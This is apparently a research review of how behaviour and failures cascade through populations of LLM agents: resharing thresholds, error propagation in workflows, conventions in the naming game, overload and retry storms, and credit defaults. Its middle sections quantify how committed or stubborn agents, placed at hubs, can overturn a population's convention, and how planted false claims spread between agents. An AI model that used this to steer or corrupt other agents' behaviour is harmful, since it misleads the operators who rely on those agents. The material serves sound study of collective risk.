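Here A(k, q) is the probability that an agent with k links becomes active when each of its other k − 1 neighbours is active with probability q. It is the sum over m of the binomial probability that m of those neighbours are active, multiplied by F(m, k), the probability that an agent with m of its k neighbours active is itself active. In Watts's model F(m, k) is 1 if m/k is at least φ and 0 otherwise. Applying the equation repeatedly from q = 0 raises q until it settles, and a similar average over all agents then gives the final size.

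At z = 7 and φ = 0.18, where one agent alone can have almost no effect, starting with 20 agents in a population of 10,000 (0.2%) ends up at about 1% of the population, while starting with 30 (0.3%) reaches almost the whole population.

### Measuring a language model's threshold

All of this assumes values for the thresholds. Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured them in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Their agents simulate social-media users deciding whether to reshare a political post. The prompt instructs the agent to maximise engagement, shows the post, states how many of the accounts the agent follows support the post (m out of k), and asks for a yes or a no. All agents run on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model.

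For each post, they asked the question 200 times for every possible m at 147 values of k between 1 and 155. They call the fraction of yes answers f(m, k). Separately, they ran live populations of 1,000 agents, querying the model for every decision. At the start, a random fraction of agents had already shared the post. They asked agents again whenever more of their contacts shared it, and an agent that had shared it could not undo this. They used three kinds of network: random with an average of two links per agent, random with an average of five, and a network with hubs, in which most agents had three to five links and a few had over a hundred.

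Watts's assumption that only the fraction of contacts matters did not hold for these agents. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A rule based only on the number of contacts who have shared also fails. Sharing becomes more likely than not at around 30% of contacts for an agent with 20 contacts (about 6) and around 10% for one with 152 (about 15). Human data can't replace these measurements either. Baumann and Starnini cite work in which Skype users' thresholds did not appear to depend on their number of contacts, and other work in which well-connected Twitter users were less likely to share any given message.

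Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. The last three columns of the table give the starting share at which the cascade would reach half the population, according to the theory.

| Post | Shares if 1 of 2 contacts has | Shares if 1 of 3 has | Start needed, 2 links | Start needed, 5 links | Start needed, hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 41% | 20% | 21% | 10% | 6% |
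| "Migration must be stopped." | 4% | 2% | over 30% | 21% | 13% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 69% | 23% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 100% | 82% | 1.6% | 6% | 4% |

Changing the word "limited" to "stopped" cut the agents' response to a single sharer by a factor of ten. An operator who tested agents on one wording and deployed them where the wording differed could badly misjudge the tipping point.

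### From single answers to a forecast

The measured f(m, k) cannot go straight into Gleeson and Cahalane's equation, because an agent gets a fresh chance to share each time another contact does. Suppose it shares with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared and 0.5 when two have. By the time two have shared, it has declined twice with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it has shared with probability 0.6. In general,

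F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

This F replaces Watts's all-or-nothing rule in the equation. An agent that decides at random on each exposure behaves exactly like one that drew a fixed threshold at the start, so a thousand copies of one language model can act like Granovetter's crowd of people with different thresholds.

With the measured response, the theory closely matched the live populations on all three kinds of network. It predicted which cascades would grow smoothly as the starting share rose and which would jump. On the sparsest network, for example, only the gun post jumped. Its branching ratio, as defined by Watts, was 0.79, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. Because that ratio is below 1, a single agent could not have set off a large cascade, but from a starting share of 1.6%, the post reached about 73% of agents.

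The agreement is a limited test, because the agents have no memory and know only the post, m and k. The measured probabilities therefore describe them completely, and Baumann and Starnini say they expected the match. The comparison does test whether 200 queries per point are enough and whether the equation's simplifications make its predictions less accurate. The post about the police still spread somewhat earlier than predicted, and the one about limiting migration slightly earlier. Sampling error in the smallest probabilities might explain this, but Baumann and Starnini do not establish the cause.

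The equation also assumes that an agent's neighbours are rarely neighbours of one another. Real networks are often clustered, which breaks this assumption. *The unreasonable effectiveness of tree-based theory for networks with clustering* (2010) compared the theory of Watts's model with simulations on several real networks. The theory predicted the tipping point correctly for a Facebook network and a map of the internet, but not for the others. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) extends the method to clustered networks, but the forecaster then has to know how clustered the network is.

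### What goes wrong if the test ignores the number of contacts

A simpler test would measure one response curve and apply it to every agent. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging their curves over the numbers of contacts found in a network, so that the result depended only on the fraction. They compared the predicted final sizes for starting shares from 0.5% to 30%. Across the twelve combinations of post and network, the forecast was off by an average of 14 percentage points of the population, and by 36 in the worst case.

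The error was largest on the network with hubs. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of that population but contribute 94% of the curves in a plain average, and their curves are more permissive. The averaged response therefore predicted a mass cascade from a start of 1% or less, when the true tipping points were between 4% and 13%. Weighting each curve by the number of agents it describes reduced the average error to 9 points, and weighting it by how often a link leads to such an agent reduced the error to 8. Both weightings made some individual forecasts worse.

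Testing agents in one large group, where each sees all the others, gave even worse predictions in nearly every case. Baumann and Starnini took the response of an agent with 155 contacts and assumed that every agent would respond the same way. When they treated it as a response to the fraction of contacts sharing a post, it predicted that every post would spread through the whole of every network, even from the smallest initial group of sharers they considered. Treating it as a response to the number of contacts sharing predicted that nothing would spread, because an agent with five contacts can never see as many sharers as it takes to make an agent with 155 contacts share.

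No simple correction factor fixes this. For the gun post on the sparse network, averaging erred in the opposite direction and missed a cascade that happened. Most agents there have few contacts, and with one of three contacts sharing, the averaged curve gave 45% where the measured response was 82%. The size of the error also depends on how close the population is to tipping. If one extra active link leads on average to g more active links, the effect of a small error in the response is multiplied by 1/(1 − g), the same factor by which failures multiply in a Hawkes process. The averaging error vanishes only when every agent has the same number of contacts.

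These results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts, with agents that make one kind of decision and remember nothing. A stronger model may well respond differently. The numbers are of little use for any deployed system, but one clear example is enough to show that the number of contacts can change an agent's response, and anyone who leaves this factor out of a test now has to justify the omission.

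### Workflows in which agents pass on work

In a workflow, an agent typically reads messages from a few fixed senders and does something more complicated than answering yes or no. Yu and colleagues' path-summing method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), tests single agents in this setting. It separately measures how much an upstream change alters what an agent reads and how much the agent's output then changes.

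In a chain where a researcher reads a planner's output and a writer reads the researcher's, the planner might pass on 80% of a change in its input, the researcher 50% and the writer 90%. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 of a change that enters at the planner would reach the final text. If the writer also reads the plan directly, and 25% of any change in the plan shows up in the writer's input that way, another 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.18 reaches the text, for a total of 0.54. The full method replaces each percentage with a small matrix covering four kinds of fault (factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance), because an agent that reads one kind may produce another.

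Yu and colleagues compared REPA with a regression that predicts the final change from the initial change alone. On questions not used for fitting, the regression's rank correlation with the measured spread averaged only 0.47, against 0.84 for REPA. But its forecasts of the amount of spread were almost as accurate, with an average error of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.23 for REPA.

REPA can also rank conditions well but get the amount wrong on ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions built for such tests, with 150 in each of ten areas. Its rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. For questions about DNA, REPA was off by only 0.02. For photosynthesis, it ranked the conditions almost as well, with a correlation of 0.82, but was off by 0.39.

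Another reason for caution about the 0.84 is that, in these runs, the language model that scored the changes was given information about the planted error, though it was instructed not to treat that information as evidence. A later check found that the chosen scorer agreed well with stronger models on factual errors and less well on invented content, but the check used a different scoring procedure, so it does not validate the earlier scores.

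A more basic limitation is that REPA is linear. Doubling the change in an agent's input always doubles the predicted change in its output, and the effects of two messages add up. REPA therefore cannot represent an agent with a threshold, such as one that ignores a false figure from one colleague but believes it from two. For such an agent, a test that corrupts one message at a time measures no effect, so REPA also predicts no effect from two corrupted messages. The fitted coefficients also cannot be negative, so REPA cannot represent an agent that spots an obvious mistake in one message and then checks the others more carefully.

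Any change in an agent's output that the linear fit doesn't explain carries through the rest of the workflow. In the three-agent chain, an unexplained change of 0.1 in the planner's output adds 0.045 to the final error, while a change of the same size in the writer's output adds the full 0.1. Yu and colleagues derive exactly how these errors accumulate, but the errors can still be large. REPA also predicts only how much the text changes, not whether the task fails, so a large predicted change doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer.

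Even a rough ranking can help with repairs. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it with a related calculation, which subtracts the deterioration each agent inherited from its senders. The calculation picked the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for looking at each agent's own change. About 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable estimates.

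### What to measure before trusting a forecast

The test has to cover the situations that the agent will meet in the population, which vary in how many contacts it has, how many of them have acted, and what they are asking it to repeat or do. If agents read several messages at once, the test must include several false messages at once. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post to cover up to 155 contacts. The number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, so a hub with 1,000 contacts would require roughly 100 million. Their theory suggests that precision matters most for the numbers of contacts that a cascade commonly reaches, and above all near the tipping point, so a test could use fewer queries elsewhere.

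The effect of repeated exposure has to be measured separately. Suppose an agent shares a post with probability 0.05 each time it is asked, and forgets that it was asked before. Its chance of sharing the post at least once in ten exposures is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the agent instead remembers its first refusal and repeats it, the chance stays at 5%. A test that starts a fresh conversation for every question gives the same result for both agents, and most deployed agents have some form of memory.

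The forecast also assumes that agents make their decisions independently, so a shock that affects many agents at once can make it wrong even if the test accurately measures each agent's average response.

Baumann and Starnini propose adding such features one at a time, such as a persona or a memory, and measuring the response again after each addition until the forecast matches a live simulation. The simulation makes the procedure trustworthy because it can expose a variable that nobody thought to include in the test. It has to include agents with as many contacts as the most connected agents in the real population, or the forecast will depend on a guess about them.

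## How do population size and the pattern of connections change the outcome?

### How many links should each agent have?

Extra links let agents check one another's answers, but they also carry mistakes to more agents. Niu, Shu and Zhao combine the two effects in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* to find when a network can be both accurate enough and safe enough.

On the error side, let q be the probability that an agent adopts a false claim when a neighbour delivers it. This is the chance that the agent does not already hold a correction, times the chance that it adopts the claim before rejecting it. Let τ be the average number of times that an agent with the false claim delivers it over one link before correcting itself. If every agent has k links, the reproduction factor, which is this model's branching ratio, is

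R = q × τ × k,

and the claim can take off when R exceeds 1. In an uneven network, the spectral radius replaces k.

When agents check their answers, each one compares its own answer with those of all its neighbours and goes with the majority. A single link adds nothing, because two opinions either agree or tie, and breaking the tie with a coin toss leaves the accuracy unchanged. Accuracy therefore rises only with every second link. If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent with 4 links reaches 76%, one with 14 reaches 88.7%, and one with 16 reaches 90.1%. An operator who wants 90% accuracy from 32 agents needs to give each agent at least 16 links, which connects it to more than half of the others.

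Whether 16 links are safe depends on how readily agents adopt a false claim. The results below are for the worked case with τ = 0.12.

| Chance of adoption q | R at 16 links | Numbers of links that meet both demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | none |

Rearranging the links cannot bring R below 1 in the last row, because a network's spectral radius is never below its average number of links. Any network that gives every agent 16 or more links therefore has an R of at least 1.28. With that many links, spreading them evenly gives the lowest R, and only better rejection or faster correction of false claims can lower it further.

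So far, we have assumed that each new link adds messages. If the budget is fixed at, say, 1.8 deliveries per agent, extra links only spread the same number of messages over more neighbours, and R is q × 1.8 at every density, or 1.2 when q is 2/3. But the extra links may not improve accuracy as much as the checking calculation predicts, because it assumes that every neighbour sends an answer, and a fixed budget may not allow that many messages.

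The threshold is also less sharp in a population of 32 than the formula suggests. Niu, Shu and Zhao ran 21,000 simulations and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents adopted the claim. With q = 1/3 and a fixed amount of contact per link, the share of runs with an outbreak rose from 5% at 16 links, where R is 0.64, to 20% at 30 links, where R is 1.2. With the fixed budget and q = 2/3, R was always 1.2, but the share still varied between 16% and 28% depending on the number of links.

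The minimum of 16 links is probably too optimistic, because it depends on agents making their mistakes independently. If all 32 agents are wrong on the same 15% of questions, adding links cannot raise accuracy above 85%, and false claims still spread as easily as before.

An experiment with live agents adds little. Niu, Shu and Zhao gave six copies of grok-4.3 invented questions with two possible answers, planted a false answer at one agent, and compared networks with two, four and five links per agent. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours adopted the false answer in the first step. But the prompt gave each agent a reliability figure for its own source (from 0.74 to 0.90) and rated every neighbour's report at 0.80. The model followed these figures in all 420 decisions, so only the two agents with sources below 0.80 ever adopted the false answer, and the first-step averages are just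 a third of the number of links. In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents with two links and 33% with four or five, and 33% was the most that the design allowed. The experiment therefore can't show how easily a language model believes a neighbour without being given reliability figures.

### A language model as a table of probabilities

Most of the evidence on larger populations comes from the naming game, in which two randomly drawn agents each choose a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last few games, usually five, and does not know that it belongs to a population. The words stand in for any convention that is useful only if others share it, such as a date format.

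In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had actual language models play the game, mostly in groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from. Groups of each of the four models settled on a single letter, and for three of the models this happened within 15 rounds. A round has as many games as there are agents. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

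Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference at the start. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between Q and M, M made up 51% of first choices, which is consistent with chance, but 56% of third choices. The bias came from how the model reacted to failure, so a test of first choices alone would have missed it. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Each additional M then made M a better choice for the other agents.

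Live games become too expensive long before a population reaches 100,000. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the live model with a table. With two words, each remembered game has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five games has

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible memories. For each one, they gave the model the matching prompt and read off the scores that it assigned to the two words at the point where its answer begins. The prompt required the answer before any reasoning, so they knew where to look. They converted the scores into probabilities and stored them. A simulated agent looks up its current memory and draws a word at random with the stored probabilities. One round among 100,000 agents takes 200,000 such choices, and none of them requires the model.

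To check the method, the researchers compared one table, for Phi-4 with the words "his" and "her" and a memory of three games, with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories. The table differed significantly (at the 5% level) from the live answers for four memories, about as many as expected by chance, and in all four cases both favoured the same word. In three combinations of model and word pair, live and simulated groups of various sizes also settled on each word at similar rates.

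This is good evidence that the tables reproduce this game. But the method works because the game is so small. A table for agents that remember ten games would need 1.4 million entries, and one for ten words and a memory of five games would need about ten billion. Nobody could build such a table for an agent that reads free text and keeps notes.

### What changes as a group grows

Flint and colleagues made tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and for eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes. In small groups, either word could usually win. As the groups grew, one word won more often, and beyond a certain size it won whenever the group reached agreement. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

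In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can put one word into most agents' memories. In a large group, luck averages out and the small asymmetries in the table decide the outcome. These asymmetries can favour a different word from the one a single agent prefers. A lone Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". An operator who tests 24 agents and sees each word win in some runs therefore can't assume that the outcome would also vary with 10,000 agents.

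De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found almost the opposite: large groups often failed to agree. Their agents have no memory. Each one in turn receives a list of all the other agents' current opinions, which are just the letters "k" and "z", and chooses one. Let m be the lead of "k", meaning the share of agents that hold "k" minus the share that hold "z". The probability of choosing "k" is then close to

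P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. When 60% of agents hold "k", m is 0.2. An agent then chooses "k" 55% of the time if β = 0.5, and 77% of the time if β = 3. Below β = 1, agents follow a slim majority less than proportionally, so the lead fades. Above 1, it grows.

Complete agreement takes a stronger force. Even when all the others agree, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number is below one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could fully agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a high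 enough β at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried.

Exceeding these limits has only a small effect, because they concern the last few dissenters. With β = 2, the formula allows full agreement only up to about 55 agents, but a much larger group would still have about 98% of its agents on one side.

With newer models, the majority force may not weaken as the group grows. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similar task that used meaningful opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", instead of letters. They tested three of the models, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500, and the majority force stayed level or rose slightly as the group grew. The earlier decline therefore probably came at least partly from older models' difficulty with long lists.

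The two kinds of experiment also differ in what an agent sees. In the naming game, an agent remembers five games regardless of population size, so a larger group changes only how much random variation averages out. In the experiments with lists, the prompt gets longer as the population grows, and an agent may respond differently to a longer list, as Baumann and Starnini's agents did when they had more contacts.

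### How few agents can overturn a convention?

Researchers test how firmly a convention holds by adding committed agents, which use the rival word in every game. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the rest. In laboratory experiments with people, it was about 25%. Flint Ashery and colleagues found values from 2% for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. With Llama 3.1 70B, a population using the weaker word switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

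Much of this range comes from which two words are competing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured every switch among eight names of emotions. In simulated populations based on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the rest from one name to another, but the reverse switch took more than 63%. The critical mass, the share of agents needed to cause a switch, rose or fell as the population grew and then settled. An estimate from a sufficiently large simulation should therefore hold for a still larger population, but one from a small simulation can be too high or too low.

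Committed agents can sometimes replace a convention in two steps, first moving the population to a third word and then from there to the word they want. For some pairs of words, this works even though no number of committed agents could make the switch directly. However, fewer than 10% of the two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

The change can also outlast the agents that caused it. De Marzo and colleagues' 2026 model adds a bias h to the formula,

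P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where h is the size of the opposing lead that would exactly cancel an agent's own preference. If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough (below 0.27 when β = 2), a population can remain stuck on the opinion that its agents would otherwise reject. More than 60% of the 100 opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and later left, and the ordinary agents kept the new opinion. On energy, where the bias was stronger, the ordinary agents returned to their original view even after 225 stubborn agents had come and gone.

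### Hubs and quiet corners

In all these experiments, any agent could meet or observe any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the tables for the same four models and eleven word pairs to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network. In the first, every agent can meet every other. In the second, each agent has exactly four randomly chosen neighbours. In the other two, each agent has at least four links, but the number of links varies only slightly between agents in one, while the other has pronounced hubs.

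In the two uneven networks, with 10,000 agents, the committed agents occupied either the hubs, random positions or the positions with the fewest links. The table gives the median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions of change.

| Network | Average links | At hubs | At random | At low-degree agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronounced hubs | 8.6 | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Slightly uneven | 4.8 | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

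On the network with pronounced hubs, an attacker would need about 260 agents at the hubs, 1,600 at random or 3,500 at the edges.

Hubs seem to have this advantage mainly because they play more often. Each step of the simulation picks a link at random, so an agent with 50 links plays ten times as often as one with five. On the more uneven network, the best-connected 2.6% of agents, a random 16%, and the least-connected 35% each hold about 16% of all link ends. On the slightly uneven network, the corresponding share is about 13% for all three placements. The committed agents apparently need a certain share of all games, whether a few hubs or many less-connected agents play them. If that is right, an agent with few links but a very high rate of messages could have as much influence as a hub, and a cap on each agent's messages would protect a convention better than guarding the hubs alone. De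 Marzo and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a minority that posts more than its share can appear larger than it is.

The medians hide large differences between words. For QwQ with the pair "gay" and "straight", committed agents at random positions had to make up 99% of the population to overturn one word and 1.3% to overturn the other. Moving them to the hubs only reduced the 99% to 98%. An operator therefore needs to know the current convention and its rivals before a map of the hubs is of much use.

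### Why sparse networks slow agreement and sometimes rescue it

An agent with few links keeps meeting the same partners, so neighbours settle on a word among themselves and then resist a different word from the rest of the population. QwQ populations with four links per agent took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as fully connected ones, depending on the pair of words. With 16 links per agent, they took at most 1.8 times as long for any pair.

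Passaro and colleagues tested this explanation by reshuffling the agents' partners before each game while keeping each agent's number of links the same. On the network with pronounced hubs, the agents then typically reached agreement 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases.

Yet the same local loyalty can produce agreement where free mixing produces none. In fully connected populations of 1,000 or more, Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old", because each agent kept meeting partners that used different words. With four fixed neighbours each, they agreed in every run within 64 to 79 rounds, even at 100,000 agents. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners, no run reached agreement, so the agents needed to meet the same partners repeatedly rather than simply to have few of them.

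These networks help only within narrow limits. On the network with pronounced hubs, populations given the pair "young" and "old" agreed in 7% of runs at 1,000 agents and in none at larger sizes. Large fully connected Llama populations also failed to agree when given "more" and "less". With that pair, giving each agent four fixed neighbours cut the time to agreement in a group of 200 from about 189,000 rounds to 87, but populations of 1,000 agreed in only 10% of runs and larger ones in none.

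The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, for example, "she" beat "he" in every run where all agents were connected to each other, but lost every run where each agent had four neighbours.

### Which results hold for every model?

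The order of the placements is the most consistent finding. Committed agents at the hubs never needed a larger share of the population than those at random positions, and those at random positions never needed a larger share than those with the fewest links. The comparison means little for Llama's weaker words, because in six of nine pairs 32 or fewer committed agents out of 10,000 were enough wherever they were placed.

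Sparse networks consistently slowed agreement for GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ. Llama showed no such pattern, and for three of its word pairs the ranking of the networks by speed of agreement was completely reversed.

Whether a sparse network makes a convention easier to overturn also depends on the model. These are the median critical masses for committed agents at random positions. The stronger word is the one that usually wins in a fully connected population.

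| Model | Stronger word, four links | Stronger word, fully connected | Weaker word, four links | Weaker word, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A test in a fully connected population would overstate how secure the convention is for GPT-4o, for Phi-4 and for QwQ's weaker words, but understate it for Llama's stronger words. QwQ's stronger words and Llama's weaker ones show no clear trend. Results from only four models, all well behind the current ones, can't establish which pattern is normal.

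The length of agents' memory may matter as much as the network. Passaro and colleagues fixed memory at five games. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) studied groups of 16 in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. They treat memory length and network structure as together determining whether agents agree or split into local camps.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reaches the much more sceptical conclusion in its title, using a different task in which agents hold a degree of confidence in a proposition instead of choosing between two words. The experiment covered eight models, with 1,620 runs each on several kinds of network. Committed agents made up at most 10% of the populations, which is below the median critical mass for random placement on both of Passaro and colleagues' uneven networks. The experiment may therefore not have reached the range in which the network matters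 most for tipping.

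## How does one agent's breakdown overload or bankrupt others?

When an agent stops working, its tasks go to substitutes, which may then have more work than they can handle. If it owed money, its creditors receive less than they expected. The agent can harm others in these ways without sending them any false messages. How far the harm spreads depends on how much spare capacity or cash the others have, which the models of spreading errors leave out.

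### When the substitutes have too little room

The standard model of overload comes from Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. In each time step, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of something, such as data or energy, along the shortest path between them. A node's load L is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α) × L,

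where α is the safety margin. When a node fails, the traffic takes other paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the process repeats until no remaining node has too much to carry.

AI agents usually choose a substitute from a list rather than by the shortest path, but the same capacity rule applies. Suppose agents send 1,000 requests a minute to four interchangeable services, each able to handle 25% more than its normal load. When one service fails, the other three split its requests equally.

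| Service | Normal load | Capacity | Load after P fails | Load after Q fails | Load after R fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 125 | – | – | – |
| Q | 100 | 125 | 133 | – | – |
| R | 300 | 375 | 333 | 400 | – |
| S | 500 | 625 | 533 | 600 | 1,000 |

When P, one of the two smallest services, fails, the other three fail too, although together they could handle 1,125 requests. If they had split P's requests in proportion to their size, their loads would have been 111, 333 and 556, and none of them would have failed.

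If S fails, no way of dividing its 500 requests among the other three services helps, because they have room for only 125 more. When a service with a share s of the total load fails, and the rest take over its work in proportion to their size, each survivor's load rises by s/(1 − s). Each survivor therefore needs spare capacity equal to 25% of its current load to cover the loss of a service with a fifth of the total, and 100% to cover the loss of one with half. The three survivors could instead turn away 375 requests and keep answering the other 625.

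Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes. In networks with hubs, removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carried little load. But when each node could handle 20% more than its normal load, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Networks in which every node had three links suffered no cascade even with 5% spare capacity. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, losing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node could handle twice its normal load. Removing the nodes with the most links did not set off such cascades in the grid, so an operator has to measure traffic as well as count connections to find the dangerous nodes.

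The next node to fail may also be far from the last one. The 2015 paper *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* gives an example from a version of the model in which links fail instead of nodes. An operator who watches only an agent's immediate neighbours could miss a distant failure.

*Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) found that deliberately removing selected nodes or links right after the initial failure drastically reduces the cascade. Nodes in the paper's model create traffic as well as carry it, so removing a node also removes some demand. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to pause the less important ones before the surviving services fail.

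### Retries that prolong an overload

In Motter and Lai's model, failed nodes never recover. An overloaded language-model service may instead reject requests, which agents then resend. These retries can keep the service overloaded after the original cause has passed.

*ContinuityBench* (2026), a benchmark for moving conversations from one model provider to another, documents such a case with Google's Gemini as the fallback. It describes 100 requests switching at once to a provider that allows 15 a minute. The provider accepts a few and rejects the rest, which are all retried together exactly two seconds later. In the tests, the software routing the requests crashed and the fallback provider remained unavailable.

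Retrying 85 rejected requests every two seconds produces 2,550 attempts a minute. If the limit counted only accepted requests, 15 would still get through each minute, and all 100 would be done within about seven minutes. A permanent lockout requires another cause, such as a limit that also counts rejected attempts or a router that crashes under the load.

The recommended remedy is for agents to wait longer after each rejection before retrying, with some random variation so that they do not all retry at once. This spreads out a burst of requests but does not add capacity. If 100 agents each need one answer a minute, a service limited to 15 a minute will fall behind however the requests are timed.

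*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that use several model providers, lists the same retry storm as a danger for uncoordinated agents. It also recommends a circuit breaker, which stops all calls to a failing provider for a while. The catalogue includes a script that simulates the storm, but its evidence from a running system comes from the ContinuityBench test, so the two sources count as one observation.

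How agents retry also affects the total load. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of calls to language models returned errors. Suppose a task takes 20 calls and errors are independent. An agent that repeats only the failed call needs 21 calls on average, while one that restarts the whole task after each error needs 36. If an overload raises the error rate to 10%, the first agent needs 22 calls and the second needs 72, so the agent that restarts doubles its demand on a service that is already overloaded.

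Even this may be too optimistic, because it treats every attempt as a fresh start. *Why Retrying Fails* points out that a failed attempt usually stays in the text the language model reads, where it can spoil the next attempt. In the paper's mathematical model, clearing that text before retrying always reduces the number of attempts. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) examines what retries leave behind inside an overloaded language-model engine.

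### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version 2010) models this mutual dependence with two random networks of equal size. Each node has one partner in the other network, and it works only if that partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

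Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and k the average number of links per node in each network. The share P that still works at the end satisfies

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))².

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working part. It is squared because the node and its partner both need such a link. The equation for a single network is the same without the square.

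The square makes the collapse abrupt. When P is small, the bracket is close to kP. In a single network, which has no square, the right-hand side is about pkP. Even a tiny working part can then sustain itself as long as pk is above 1, and the working part shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage increases. With the square, the right-hand side is about pk²P², which is less than P when P is small enough. A small working part therefore keeps losing nodes until none are left, and only a large one can survive.

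With four links per node, the whole system collapses if more than about 39% of nodes fail at the start. Just below that threshold, 31% of all nodes still work at the end. A single network with the same initial damage would keep 54% of its nodes working, and would not collapse completely until 75% had failed.

A collapse can also slow down partway through, and an operator might well conclude that the worst was over. In Buldyrev and colleagues' equations, after an initial loss of 40%, the share still working falls to 53%, then 43%, then 39%. It falls by only one to three percentage points at each of the next nine stages, then drops to zero by the fifteenth stage.

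Hubs help a single network withstand random failures, but they make interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in another, and when that node loses its last link, the hub fails too.

AI agents and computing services could depend on each other in this way if a cloud company used agents to restart its servers and ran those agents on the same servers. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, describes a stack of eleven layers, from hardware and power up to the agents. Xing and Lin expect failures to travel mostly upwards but sometimes downwards, and call for maps of the dependencies between layers. They present this as an open research problem and report no experiments.

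The abrupt collapse also depends on assumptions that often won't hold for agents. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, no node has a backup partner, and a node stops working when it is disconnected from the largest connected group. But an agent that answers customers' questions can keep working when disconnected from other agents, as long as its model and data are available.

### Who gets paid when someone cannot pay

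If agents buy from one another on credit, a missed payment can leave the creditor unable to pay its own debts. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out what everyone ends up paying. Each participant pays either everything it owes or, if it has too little, everything it has:

payment = the smaller of (total debts) and (own cash + payments received).

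Creditors of the same rank share whatever a defaulter pays in proportion to their claims.

Suppose purchasing agent A owes agent B 10, and B owes agent C 10. A can pay only 4, and B has 3 of its own, so B can pay C only 7. B loses its 3, and C loses the other 3 of A's shortfall of 6. Someone checking B alone beforehand would have found nothing wrong, because A owed B as much as B owed C, and B also had 3 in cash.

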